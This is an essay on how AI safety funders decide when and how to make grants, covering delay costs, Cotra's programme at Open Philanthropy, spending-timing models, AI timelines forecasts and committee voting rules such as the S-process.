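There is so little evidence that anyone can judge whole directions that the funder in the running example might decide its credences of 50%, 30% and 20% are too confident. Suppose it gives them 40% weight and gives 60% to the view that A, B and C are equally likely to be useful. Its credences become 40%, 32% and 28%. With constant returns, it should still give everything to A, but expect 0.40 units of good instead of 0.50.

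With logarithmic returns, the best budget changes from $50 million, $30 million and $20 million to $40 million, $32 million and $28 million, but this hardly affects the chance of success. If the useful direction could cost anything from $1 million to $10 billion to complete, as in the earlier example, the new budget has a 38.2% chance of success, compared with 37.9% for the old one and 20% for giving everything to A.

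## What does it cost to delay grants while forming a view?

A funder that doubts its credences can try to improve them before it makes grants. It could spend a year reading papers, talking to researchers and writing down why each direction might work. But researchers would go without its money that year, while AI systems kept improving. Ajeya Cotra tried to build this kind of understanding at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and described the attempt in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice.

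### Cotra's attempt

Cotra joined Open Philanthropy in 2016 and spent more than six years there on research, including long reports about the future of AI, before she made a grant. In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its foundation had promised grants to hundreds of people, who now expected to lose the money or feared having to pay it back. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for emergency funding, and Cotra made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks.

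Many of Cotra's grantees were academics working on interpretability or on making models robust to attack. She thought the grants were reasonable bets, but nobody had spelled out how the research would lead to a technique that could help prevent an AI takeover. By her account, most of the foundation's decisions on technical safety grants between 2015 and 2022 rested on rules of thumb, such as whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety.

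In 2023, the foundation's technical safety programme had no leader, because everyone who had worked on it had left. Cotra took it over late that year and set out to form inside views about which research directions mattered most. She wanted to defend grants the way she could defend her own research. If a critic told her that interpretability had achieved little in four years, she wanted a better answer than that the foundation should support a range of things.

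She couldn't do this for every grant, because past grantees needed renewals and people who knew the foundation kept asking for money. She decided these requests fairly quickly, relying on the applicant's research record and apparent commitment to reducing the risk, and kept the more demanding standard for a programme of her own.

That programme became a call for proposals on benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Cotra wanted early evidence of how capable agents were becoming. In the call, the foundation described a good benchmark, gave good and bad examples, and pressed applicants to set harder and more realistic tasks. She considers it by far the narrowest and most deeply justified technical call the foundation had issued by then. It led to $25 million of grants, and a broader companion call for evidence about AI's effects on the world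 led to another $2 million to $3 million. These grants account for much of the foundation's heavy spending on evaluations in 2024.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she was pretty happy with the benchmark grants, but that her wider attempt "was not a wild success". Holden Karnofsky, the manager who used to argue with her about the substance of her work, left just as she was starting. The remaining leaders had less time and knew less about AI, so they let her go ahead without deciding whether they agreed. She struggled to hire people for an approach she hadn't fully worked out, and suspects she might have finished the benchmark grants faster alone. By mid-2024 she was burnt out, and that September she began a four-month break.

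Much of this went wrong for reasons of management and temperament, so her experience is weak evidence about whether inside views improve grants.

### What study changes

Cotra fairly presents the case against her own approach. To form a view on how control or interpretability fits into a larger plan, a funder has to talk to many people and write a lot, and it isn't making grants in the meantime. It will probably find reasonable people on both sides, and Cotra agrees that even then it shouldn't fully back its own view. So it will end up spreading its bets and relying on advisers, which it could have done at the start. A sceptic could say that Cotra might have funded twice as much with less effort by taking the easiest opportunities in ten different areas.

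She replies that study changes the details of what a funder supports, even when it barely changes how the funder divides the money. Once she had a view, she could work with researchers to find the version of their idea that best served her goals, and encourage them to pursue it. She thinks there are other benefits too, but admits that they are nebulous and that she may not defend them well.

Studies of peer review test whether reviewers can tell which finished proposals are better, but Cotra was changing the proposals, so the studies don't settle whether she is right. A funder that ranks applicants badly might still help by telling ten of them that their tests are too easy.

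A funder that shapes many projects also spreads its own mistakes among them. If Cotra was wrong about what makes a benchmark informative, the same error could affect most of the $25 million. Researchers designing benchmarks without her guidance would probably have made more varied mistakes.

A funder can also pay someone else to do the studying and keep making grants in the meantime. Cotra thinks that under different leaders, Open Philanthropy would probably have funded a group such as the Future of Humanity Institute, or now the research organisation Forethought, to think about AI strategy instead of doing so much of it in-house. But staff who have only read another group's conclusions might find it harder to help a researcher redesign an experiment.

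### Too few grantmakers

Grants can be delayed for months even when nobody is using the time to form a view. Cotra once wrote that she was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked primarily on funding technical research. Her colleague Peter Favaloro, who was setting up a second technical team, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held the work back too much. But he added that when the foundation looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

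Favaloro's two observations are consistent if good projects rarely arrive complete. Staff then have to find a founder, suggest an experiment or write a call for proposals, each of which takes longer than judging an application.

More recent accounts describe the same shortage of grantmakers. One who left Coefficient Giving's AI governance team in 2026 guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world work full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. If they direct $1 billion this year, each will be responsible for an average of $17 million to $33 million. The former grantmaker had regularly seen promising proposals rejected or left waiting because nobody had time to assess them. Coefficient Giving paused its open call for governance proposals partly so that staff could spend more time creating projects.

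On this account, grantmakers have little time for deep study. They might know one or two subjects well but have to defer to others on much of the rest. This grantmaker spent about a third of their time on other work, such as advising grantees and writing memos. But even a week spent on a neglected subject could turn up exciting opportunities, because so few people had looked.

Because of the shortage, time spent on study delays more grants. If a grantmaker responsible for $25 million a year spends a month reading about debate, she holds up about $2 million of other grants unless a colleague can take them over. Hiring someone to take them over may therefore improve her decisions more than any particular research report would. It could also bring in more money, since donors are more willing to give when they trust someone to find and check projects.

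### The break-even point

Suppose a year's delay costs 30% of a grant's value, perhaps because the results come later or the team breaks up. A grant that would have done 1 unit of good now does 0.7. If a year of study lets the funder choose a grant that is 20% better, it gets 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 units, which is less than it would have got by acting at once. To break even, the study must improve the choice by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 43%. In general, if delay costs a share d of the value, then

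required improvement = d / (1 − d).

| Value lost through delay | Improvement needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 3% | 3% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |

In the running example with constant returns, the funder gives everything to A and has a 50% chance of backing the useful direction. If waiting a year reduces the value of its grants by 30%, the funder would need a 71% chance to do as well. A year's reading seems unlikely to improve its odds that much, given how little evidence there is that anyone can judge whole directions.

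Shorter delays are much easier to justify. The programme officer gives the debate laboratory a 24% chance of success. If she spends a year improving the project, she has to raise that chance to 34% to make up for the delay. If she spends a month and value falls at the same annual rate, she loses only about 3% of the value and has to raise the chance to 24.7%, which one good suggestion about the experiment could achieve.

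Study is also easier to justify if the funder can use its conclusions for several years. Suppose the funder gives the same amount every year for five years, and each year's grants are worth 30% less than the last. If it holds back only the first year's money and grants it in the second year, study has to improve the grants by just 12% to make up for the delay. But conclusions about AI research go out of date. If they improve only the grants made in the second year, they have to improve them by 21%.

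The same reasoning applies to the sceptic's complaint about Cotra's call. Suppose she could have made $50 million of quick grants but instead made $25 million of carefully designed benchmark grants, and the other $25 million waited a year and lost 30% of its value. To match the quick grants, the benchmark grants would have had to do 30% more good per dollar, or twice as much if the other $25 million was never spent. Nobody has measured either kind of grant well enough to tell whether the benchmark grants did that much better.

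Her two tracks make sense in these terms. A renewal for a productive laboratory loses value if it is delayed, and the funder may not learn much more about a team it already knows. Delaying a new programme does less harm, because there is no existing team to break up and the funder can still change every part of the design.

### Learning from small grants

Making grants can also teach a funder things that it can't find out by reading. The programme officer can't learn from a paper whether the debate laboratory will finish its experiments or how its staff react to a bad result. The training programme MATS had only five fellows at first, and an early grant let Open Philanthropy see whether the students running it could make it work. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time. But people remember the small grants that led to something large, so this success doesn't show how often a small grant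 is informative.

A small grant is most useful when its results could change the next decision. In an earlier example, two experts disagreed only about whether human judges could follow the debates. The average of their estimates was a 50% chance that judges could, and in that case the laboratory had a 60% chance of success. A $2 million grant was therefore worth 0.5 × 0.6 × $30 million = $9 million.

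Suppose a six-month experiment costing $200,000 would settle whether judges can follow the debates. If they can, the grant is worth $18 million. If they can't, the programme officer gives the $2 million to the rival project, which is worth $5 million. The two results are equally likely, so the average is $11.5 million. She then has to allow for the six-month delay and for the roughly $0.5 million of good the $200,000 would have done in the rival project.

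| Annual cost of delay | Fund debate now | Experiment first, always right | Experiment first, right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $9.0M | $11.0M | $9.2M |
| 10% | $9.0M | $10.4M | $8.7M |
| 30% | $9.0M | $9.1M | $7.6M |

If the experiment always gives the right answer, running it first is at least slightly better in every case. If it is wrong one time in five, it is worth waiting for only if delay does almost no harm. The programme officer can shorten the wait by agreeing beforehand which result will release the rest of the money, so that a success doesn't require another round of applications.

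Small grants often give a funder only limited evidence about a whole research direction. Suppose 40% of small grants succeed in a promising direction and 20% in a poor one, and the funder starts out thinking a direction is equally likely to be either. A single failure lowers the funder's credence that the direction is promising only from 50% to 43%. Even if four out of ten grants succeed, that credence rises only to 74%. A project may fail just because the team was weak or the grant was too small to pay for a proper test.

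Funders can also fail to learn from the grants they make. Cotra decided most renewals by the same rules of thumb as other familiar requests, so even after paying for several years of work, the foundation did not necessarily examine what the work had produced. Following up takes staff time, and 50 grants of $100,000 need far more of it than one grant of $5 million.

### Models of when to spend

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considers a broader version of this problem. He compares people trying to prevent a distant danger to the nearsighted. They can't yet see the danger clearly, so they may work on the wrong risk, or on a problem that others would have solved anyway. The same work is often more valuable later, when people understand the danger better.

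Ord also lists kinds of work that are worth more if done early:

- Course setting means finding out whether a movement is heading in the wrong direction. The sooner it turns, the less effort it wastes.
- Self-improvement includes training and better organisation, which pay off for longer if they come sooner.
- Growth means using labour or money to attract more of it. He thought an hour spent early on building a movement could produce a hundred hours later.
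- Serial depth matters when one stage of research has to finish before the next can begin, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord was least sure how much this one mattered.

He guessed that specific research done in 2014 could be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be ten times as valuable. He made an exception for early research that helps people learn whether a risk is real or which parts of it matter. This exception is also the best argument for small grants that test a direction.

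On Ord's account, studying before giving is a form of course setting, so a funder should do it early. But his argument for postponing specific research relied on survey estimates that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. Most funders now expect it sooner.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a mathematical model of how quickly to spend. It has a single funder that controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence build up over time but also lose relevance, and together they determine how well prepared the world is. The chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve, on which extra preparation achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again. The funder wants the largest possible total of

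chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives in a year × chance of success with the preparation made by then,

added up over all future years, with later successes counting slightly less. The table gives the approximate share of its money that the funder should spend each year up to 2030.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
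|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year. If safety is hard, the funder has to spend fast to reach the steep part of the curve in time when AGI is close, but can save up and get there later when AGI is far away. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule improved the funder's results by 39% in the medium case with AGI around 2030, but by less than 2% in the hard case with AGI around 2050.

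The model also gives a rough estimate of how much research is lost when a funder stops making grants in order to study. Cook and Corlouer guessed that doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research. On that assumption, a funder that grants nothing for a year and twice as much the next gets about 38% less research over the two years than one that spends evenly. To make up for this, study would have to make the second year's research 62% more valuable. These figures apply to a funder that pays for the whole field. If a small foundation pauses its grants for a year, most of the field's research continues, and the foundation's money will be almost as useful the following year.

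These figures shouldn't carry much weight. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook, who chose the values, admitted that some were chosen in as little as five minutes. In another model of the same trade-off, the optimal spending rate near the median date for AGI was only about 3% a year. Cook and Corlouer also assumed that returns to spending stay the same over time, although they knew that funders lacked people to vet projects. A foundation that suddenly tried to spend 30% of its money a year would soon have too few grantmakers to vet the projects.

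They also assumed that unspent money grows steadily. Their model, published on 24 October 2022, included $17 billion of Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune in the $32.3 billion that effective altruist donors had available. His exchange, FTX, collapsed the next month, and Cotra was soon making emergency grants to people affected by the collapse.

### How soon powerful AI might arrive

The harm from a year's delay depends heavily on how much time is left. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In its next update, the project shortened its forecasts slightly again and expressed somewhat more confidence in them. Even without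 a delay, a two-year grant starting at the end of 2026 would finish after Kokotajlo's median date.

Other forecasters expect AGI to be decades away. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The institute used a demanding definition of AGI: AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical.

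Ord's own forecast, in *Broad Timelines*, falls between these. His median is 2038 for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. He thinks informed people disagree so much that nobody should be confident of a narrow range. He also reproduces Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, which has a median of 2030 but still leaves a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years.

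A funder can use such forecasts to estimate how much value a grant loses when it is delayed. Suppose a grant is worthless if its results arrive after very powerful AI does, and that delay does no other harm. Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 72% chance that such AI won't have arrived by January 2029, and a 37% chance that it won't have arrived by January 2033. The chance that the results arrive in time therefore falls by about 15% a year between those dates. Ord sees a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, or about 4% a year. The institute's figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, or about 2% a year.

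| Forecast | Value lost through a year's delay | Improvement study must make |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, for results due between 2029 and 2033 | 15% | 18% |
| Ord | 4% | 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 2% | 2% |

The three forecasts define powerful AI differently, so they are only roughly comparable. Kokotajlo's figures also seem to predate his latest revisions, and using those would raise the estimated loss from delay. The institute's panel may expect powerful AI too late, since forecasters in its earlier tournament underestimated AI progress. But none of the forecasts comes near the 30% in the break-even example. To reach 30%, a funder would have to expect powerful AI even sooner than Kokotajlo did or think that delay does other damage, such as losing a good team.

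If a year's delay would move a grant's results from January 2031 to January 2032, a funder that trusts Kokotajlo and the institute's experts equally should expect the grant to lose about 7% of its value. That is less than 9%, the midpoint of the losses implied by the two forecasts, because on Kokotajlo's forecast the results would quite possibly come too late even without the delay, which leaves less value to lose by waiting.

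Better forecasts may not help much with deciding how fast to spend. In an extension of Cook and Corlouer's model, changing the funder's credence in short timelines by less than ten percentage points made little or no difference to how well the funder did. A funder roughly undecided between short and medium timelines therefore gains little from refining its estimate, while one that is nearly certain of either has more to gain from checking whether it is wrong.

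Timelines also affect which projects are worth studying. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that forecasts have moved earlier, and that many preparations may not be ready in time if the shortest credible forecasts are right. A programme officer who expects powerful AI in 2028 has little reason to spend months studying a research direction that needs ten years.

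Ord warns against taking this too far. At the end of the essay, he considers writing a book that needs five years to have an effect. On his forecast, the book has a one-in-five chance of being too late, so it keeps 80% of its expected value, and a second-best project could easily be worth less than that. He thinks people working on AI risk probably undervalue projects that take five years or more. But he also thinks AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work more valuable today. According to Wiblin's summary of an August 2026 interview, Ord said broad timelines call for a balanced portfolio.

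Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, suggests that funding has more leverage in reducing the risk of AI takeover if fully automated AI research arrives nearer to ten years from now than two. Money is harder to use quickly than the time of existing researchers, because new organisations need time to start and new researchers need time to train. Researchers who already know the field can start at once, so they may reduce the risk most if AI arrives soon. A funder that wants to be able to spend quickly in that case has to recruit and train grantmakers beforehand.

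## What rules do funders use to combine judgements?

When several people have judged the same proposal, a funder needs a rule for turning their opinions into a decision. The simplest rules count votes. Other funders give each evaluator a budget, or let one person decide and occasionally check that person's decisions.

### How many approvals to require

Suppose three evaluators study each proposal separately and vote yes or no. Each approves a good project 60% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, give the chance that at least k of n evaluators approve a project, if each approves it with probability p:

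chance of funding = the sum, for every j from k to n, of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j evaluators out of n. If one approval is enough, this is just the chance that the evaluators don't all say no. For a good project it is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%.

| Approvals required | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| One | 94% | 66% |
| Two (a majority) | 65% | 22% |
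| Three (unanimity) | 22% | 3% |

A stricter rule rejects more bad projects but also more good ones, so the best rule depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose 10 of 100 proposals are good, every project costs $1 million, and a good one does $30 million worth of good. A bad project wastes its money and, in a second version of the example, also has a one-in-ten chance of doing $100 million of harm.

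| Approvals required | Grants made | Net good if failures only waste money | Net good if some failures do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 68 | $212M | −$379M |
| Two | 26 | $168M | −$26M |
| Three | 5 | $60M | $36M |

Requiring only one approval is best in a field where a few successes produce most of the value and failures cost only money. Much of AI safety research looks like this, but some grants could do harm, for example by making models more capable or by giving a company false confidence in a weak safeguard. For those grants, unanimity is the only one of the three rules that does more good than harm.

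Sah and Stiglitz base the choice on the ratio of the expected loss from bad projects to the expected gain from good ones if the funder approved everything. With these evaluators, requiring one approval is best when the ratio is between 0.19 and 0.65, a majority between 0.65 and 2.3, and unanimity between 2.3 and 8. Below 0.19 the funder should fund everything without review, and above 8 it should fund nothing. The ratio is 0.31 in the harmless version of the example and 3.4 in the harmful one.

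The funder also needs enough money for 68 grants. Only 14% of the projects that pass with one approval are good, compared with 25% for a majority and 47% for unanimity. If $1 million could do more than about $2 million of good elsewhere, requiring a majority is best even when failures do no harm. Above about $6 million, requiring unanimity is best. A funder with plenty of money and few good proposals can therefore be much less strict than one that has to turn good projects away.

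The choice of rule also affects how much time reviewers spend. If all three evaluators read all 100 proposals, they write 300 reviews. If one approval is enough to fund a proposal, they can take turns and stop reviewing it once someone approves, which requires about 213 reviews in total. If approval must be unanimous, they can stop once someone objects, which requires about 145.

Sah and Stiglitz show that a larger committee should require more approvals, though the number should grow more slowly than the committee. Suppose each evaluator independently approves 60% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. With ten evaluators and one approval required, 97% of bad projects would get money. The choice of rule matters less when evaluators make the same mistakes. If three evaluators with these approval rates always agreed, every rule would fund 60% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and two of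 the reviews would be wasted.

People may also vote differently under a different rule. The venture capital firm Draper Fisher Jurvetson wanted to invest in more companies, so it let a single committee member's yes vote trigger an investment. *The Effect of Organizational Aggregation Structures* (2020) uses the firm to introduce its general finding that members become less willing to vote yes when fewer votes are enough, so the change may not have the effect the organisation wanted. Suppose the evaluators in the example respond to the one-approval rule by approving only 30% of good projects and 8% of bad ones. The committee then funds 66% of good projects and 22% of bad ones, almost exactly the same shares as under majority voting.

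A funder can also assess whether a project might do harm separately from whether it is promising. Suppose an additional reviewer checks for harm, catching 80% of the harmful projects and wrongly blocking 10% of the rest. In the harmful version of the example, a majority vote followed by this check does $114 million of net good, three times as much as unanimity without it. If the reviewer catches 95% of harmful projects, requiring only one approval becomes the best rule again, with about $167 million of net good. Requiring unanimity avoids harm but gives up a lot of good, because most of the projects it blocks are harmless.

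### The champion rule in venture capital

Under a champion rule, one convinced evaluator is enough to fund a project. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, asked 55 of the largest American venture capital firms how their partners vote, and 35 replied. For the youngest ("seed") companies, 60% of the firms let one partner invest whatever the others thought. Another 30% allowed it as long as nobody used a veto. For slightly older companies, the share using a champion rule fell to 20%, and for mature ones it was lower still. Most of the firms invest at every stage, so the same partners were changing their rule to suit the investment.

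In *Catching outliers*, a later version that the *Journal of Finance* accepted in 2024, the firms say they use the rule to catch exceptional companies. Malenko and colleagues built a model to see whether this makes sense. Each partner in it sees a different feature of a company, such as its team, product or market, and the company's value is the sum of its features. If features vary as heights do, with few extreme values, the best companies have many very good features, and a majority vote finds them. But if extreme values are more common, an outstanding company usually has one extraordinary feature and several mediocre ones, so only the partner who sees the extraordinary feature will want to invest.

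Malenko and colleagues used the model to simulate five partners choosing 25 investments. The chance that at least one investment returned ten times its cost was 55.7% with a champion rule, 20.2% with majority rule and 15% with unanimity. The survey doesn't show that firms using a champion rule earn more.

The model supports a champion rule for safety research only if one great strength can make up for several weaknesses, which is often false. A debate method that no company adopts protects nobody, however brilliant its theory. An evaluator who champions the debate laboratory for its theory should therefore still have to explain why companies would use the method. The model fits early, exploratory work better, because a remarkable idea can be valuable even if the first team to have it can't complete the work.

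The rule also depends on evaluators wanting the same thing. Malenko and colleagues find that if partners gain personally from particular deals, they push too many poor ones, and a majority vote works better. Venture capitalists find out within several years whether a champion was right, and they share in the losses. AI safety evaluators often know the applicants and may never learn whether a grant helped, so a funder that uses champions has to take conflicts of interest more seriously than an investor does.

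### Trusting a programme officer with half the portfolio

At a foundation with specialist staff, the main disagreement is often between a programme officer and the people above her. Karnofsky (2017), in *Projects, People and Processes*, describes three ways for decision-makers to handle this:

- They can judge each project themselves, after the programme officer has found it and made the case.
- They can choose people they trust and defer to them.
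- They can set up a process, such as a panel that scores proposals on fixed criteria, and follow the result.

Karnofsky thought that judging each project tends to waste the programme officer's knowledge. Her superiors know less about the field than she does, so she may recommend the grants she can most easily justify instead of the ones she thinks best. Fixed processes suit funders that want to avoid blame, such as governments. But applicants learn to write for the criteria, and unusual ideas are rarely funded when judgements are averaged. He preferred trusting people, because Open Philanthropy was trying to find a few very large successes and expected many failures.

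He also saw problems with trusting people. It is hard to judge someone without working with them for a long time, and a trusted person may favour friends. A funder that simply looks for impressive people will probably find those already successful in popular fields, which is a poor way to find neglected work.

Open Philanthropy's compromise was the 50/40/10 rule, which limits how much of a programme officer's spending senior staff may be unconvinced by. Toner, in *Our Grantmaking So Far*, gives the formal version:

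1. Senior staff must understand and support the case for at least 50% of the money.
2. For at least 90%, they must be able to imagine supporting the grant if they knew more. This leaves up to 40% for grants that they find plausible but don't personally believe in.
3. The last 10% needs neither, though someone still checks that the grant won't create risks for the foundation.

Suppose the programme officer has $20 million a year. Her superiors must be convinced by the case for at least $10 million of it, but need only be curious about another $8 million. If they see no case for the $2 million debate grant, she can still make it, but it uses up her whole discretionary share. Open Philanthropy has made small AI grants through its shorter discretionary process. One gave $100,000 over two years to AI Impacts, a group that studies strategic questions about AI.

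Other grants went through several stages. The programme officer first collected basic information, such as what the applicant could do with different amounts of money and who else might fund the work. She then needed permission to tell the applicant that the foundation was strongly interested, so that nobody spent weeks on a hopeless proposal. After settling the details, she wrote up the case and asked senior staff to approve it. By 2019, according to *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019), the write-up also included the best argument that the grant would achieve nothing and her reasons for rejecting that argument. The foundation encouraged her to record measurable predictions, which it could check when the grant came up for renewal.

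Under the rule, senior staff look closely at half of a grantmaker's grants to judge whether to trust her with the rest. But this sample isn't random, because the grants that outsiders can understand are likely to be conventional. She could have excellent judgement about evaluations, which her superiors follow easily, but poor judgement about agent foundations, which they find harder to follow. They would learn more by choosing a few of the hard grants at random each year and studying those thoroughly.

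The rule also applies to each programme officer separately. If every officer spends her 10% on ideas that most people reject, a foundation with $1 billion puts up to $100 million into them, which is a sizeable hedge. But the $100 million could become one large bet that no senior person understands if the officers all trained in the same place and like the same unpopular idea.

### Four grants to one institute

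Open Philanthropy's grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) show how much the choice of procedure can matter. The foundation found MIRI's work on agent foundations unusually hard to judge, and within four years it used three different procedures to decide how much to give.

| Date | Sum | How the foundation decided |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | Staff decided after a long technical review |
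| October 2017 | $3.75M over three years | Staff decided after one very favourable review |
| February 2019 | $2.65M over two years | A committee's averaged votes |
| February 2020 | $7.70M | A committee's averaged votes |

In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed the four written papers, with two advisers on each. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day.

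Most reviewers thought the work was technically non-trivial but unimpressive, although one paper impressed its outside reviewer and another got very mixed reviews. The foundation compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The advisers mostly doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for safety, and agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

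MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress. If so, their bad verdict is weak evidence about the quality of its work. Open Philanthropy also noticed that Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic adviser. He may have understood the work better, or having worked with MIRI may have made him more sympathetic to it.

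The foundation decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It still gave $500,000, partly because its own assessment was uncertain and few other funders would support such unusual research. It also wanted to reward MIRI for its early work on the alignment problem and for the time its staff had spent on the review. Making a smaller grant let the foundation back a view it mostly disagreed with, whereas a yes-or-no vote on the research would probably have given MIRI nothing.

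The 2017 decision looks much more like a champion rule. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field and an interest in AI safety wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. Open Philanthropy had found nobody with comparable credentials who was as enthusiastic. After weighing its advisers' opinions, it was still sceptical on balance, but it was more confident that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. It increased its support from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year, about half of MIRI's budget. It had also made other AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement.

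One favourable review is weak grounds for spending $3.75 million if the funder kept asking experts until one liked the work. If a funder consults ten experts, each with a 10% chance of loving a worthless project, there is a 65% chance that at least one will love it. The funder should count how many people it asked before giving one enthusiast so much weight.

From 2019, a committee set the amounts. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and outside advisers who knew the organisations well. They worked in four steps:

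1. Members read what the organisations had submitted.
2. They met to discuss the organisations, including how much more money each could use.
3. Each member divided a fixed budget among the organisations, and could save part of it for later.
4. The foundation averaged the members' budgets to get the grants.

The foundation had struggled to decide how much to give its largest grantees in effective altruism, and wanted its decisions to depend less on one person's opinions. It averaged members' proposed budgets instead of taking a majority vote so that individual judgement would still count. If one of five members wanted to give an organisation $10 million and the others wanted to give it nothing, it would get $2 million, whereas a majority vote would give it nothing. But an average can produce an amount that nobody recommended. If the organisation needs $5 million to open a laboratory, $2 million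 may achieve very little.

Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* that its view of the arguments for and against MIRI was much the same as before, and that the committee had set the final figure. The sum in the table includes a top-up made that November. Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation for the $7.7 million in 2020, of which its main funder, Good Ventures, lists $6.24 million.

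The foundation's support for MIRI therefore grew a great deal while the stated arguments hardly changed. The foundation had more money to give, and MIRI may have been able to use more. The committee's members may also have had a higher opinion of MIRI than the technical advisers did, since they knew the effective altruism community well but weren't necessarily experts in machine learning. The choice of committee members partly determines which grants get made and how large they are. The foundation ended the committee in February 2022 and gave the committee's work to two of its own teams.

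### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which allocates Jaan Tallinn's money, asks its evaluators for much more than a vote. Its procedure is called the S-process, for "simulation process", and the evaluators are called recommenders. It works roughly like this:

1. Tallinn chooses the recommenders. In one earlier round he looked for a variety of perspectives, mixed new and returning people, and left part of the choice to chance.
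2. Each recommender draws a curve for each application showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. In that earlier round, recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between them.
3. The recommenders meet several times, discuss the applications on which they differ most, and revise their curves.
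4. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each one direct more money.
5. An algorithm gives out the money. As the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explains, it takes turns between the recommenders, and uses each one's curves to decide where that person's next sum should go. In the earlier round, each turn was worth $1,000.
6. Tallinn can adjust the results.

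In a small example, three recommenders each direct $300,000 and consider two applications. Each applicant could use up to $900,000, and the value of each additional dollar falls steadily to zero at that amount. All three score the first dollar for project P at 4. The first recommender scores the first dollar for project Q at 10, and the other two score it at zero. When they take turns allocating money, the first recommender puts all of hers into Q and the others put theirs into P, so Q gets $300,000 instead of the nothing it would get under majority voting.

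Taking turns also limits what the first recommender can gain by exaggerating. If she scores Q at 100 instead of 10, Q still gets $300,000, because that is all the money she has. If the fund averaged the three sets of curves and chose the best split, Q would get $409,000 with her honest score and $804,000 with the exaggerated one.

The S-process is a champion rule in which each recommender has a budget. An applicant needs to excite only one recommender. A recommender who spends on a weak project has less left for her favourites, which gives her a reason to be choosy that a committee member with unlimited yes votes doesn't have.

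In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund added an artificial thirteenth recommender to its twelve human ones. This Synthetic Mean Recommender averages everybody's curves, weighted so that each person has equal influence. It directed $3.58 million. The table compares its recommendations for a few organisations with those of the three groups, or "tracks", of human recommenders.

| Organisation | Main (6 people) | Freedom (3) | Fairness (3) | Synthetic mean |
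|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| PIBBSS, a research fellowship programme | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour | $477,000 | $441,000 | $0 | $216,000 |
| FAR AI, a technical research group | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |

MIRI and PIBBSS depended almost entirely on champions in one track, while most of FAR AI's money came from the average. The zeros don't prove that the average recommender saw no value in MIRI, because a project has less use for another dollar once champions have funded it. But the pattern suggests that the two methods select different organisations, and a funder unsure which is better can use both.

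The choice of recommenders, and how much Tallinn trusts each, can affect where a lot of money goes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected the three people in its Freedom track to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but they recommended $13.99 million, nearly as much as the six in the Main track. The Fairness track also had three people, who recommended only $1.8 million. For 2026, the fund planned the same three tracks with the same number of recommenders in each.

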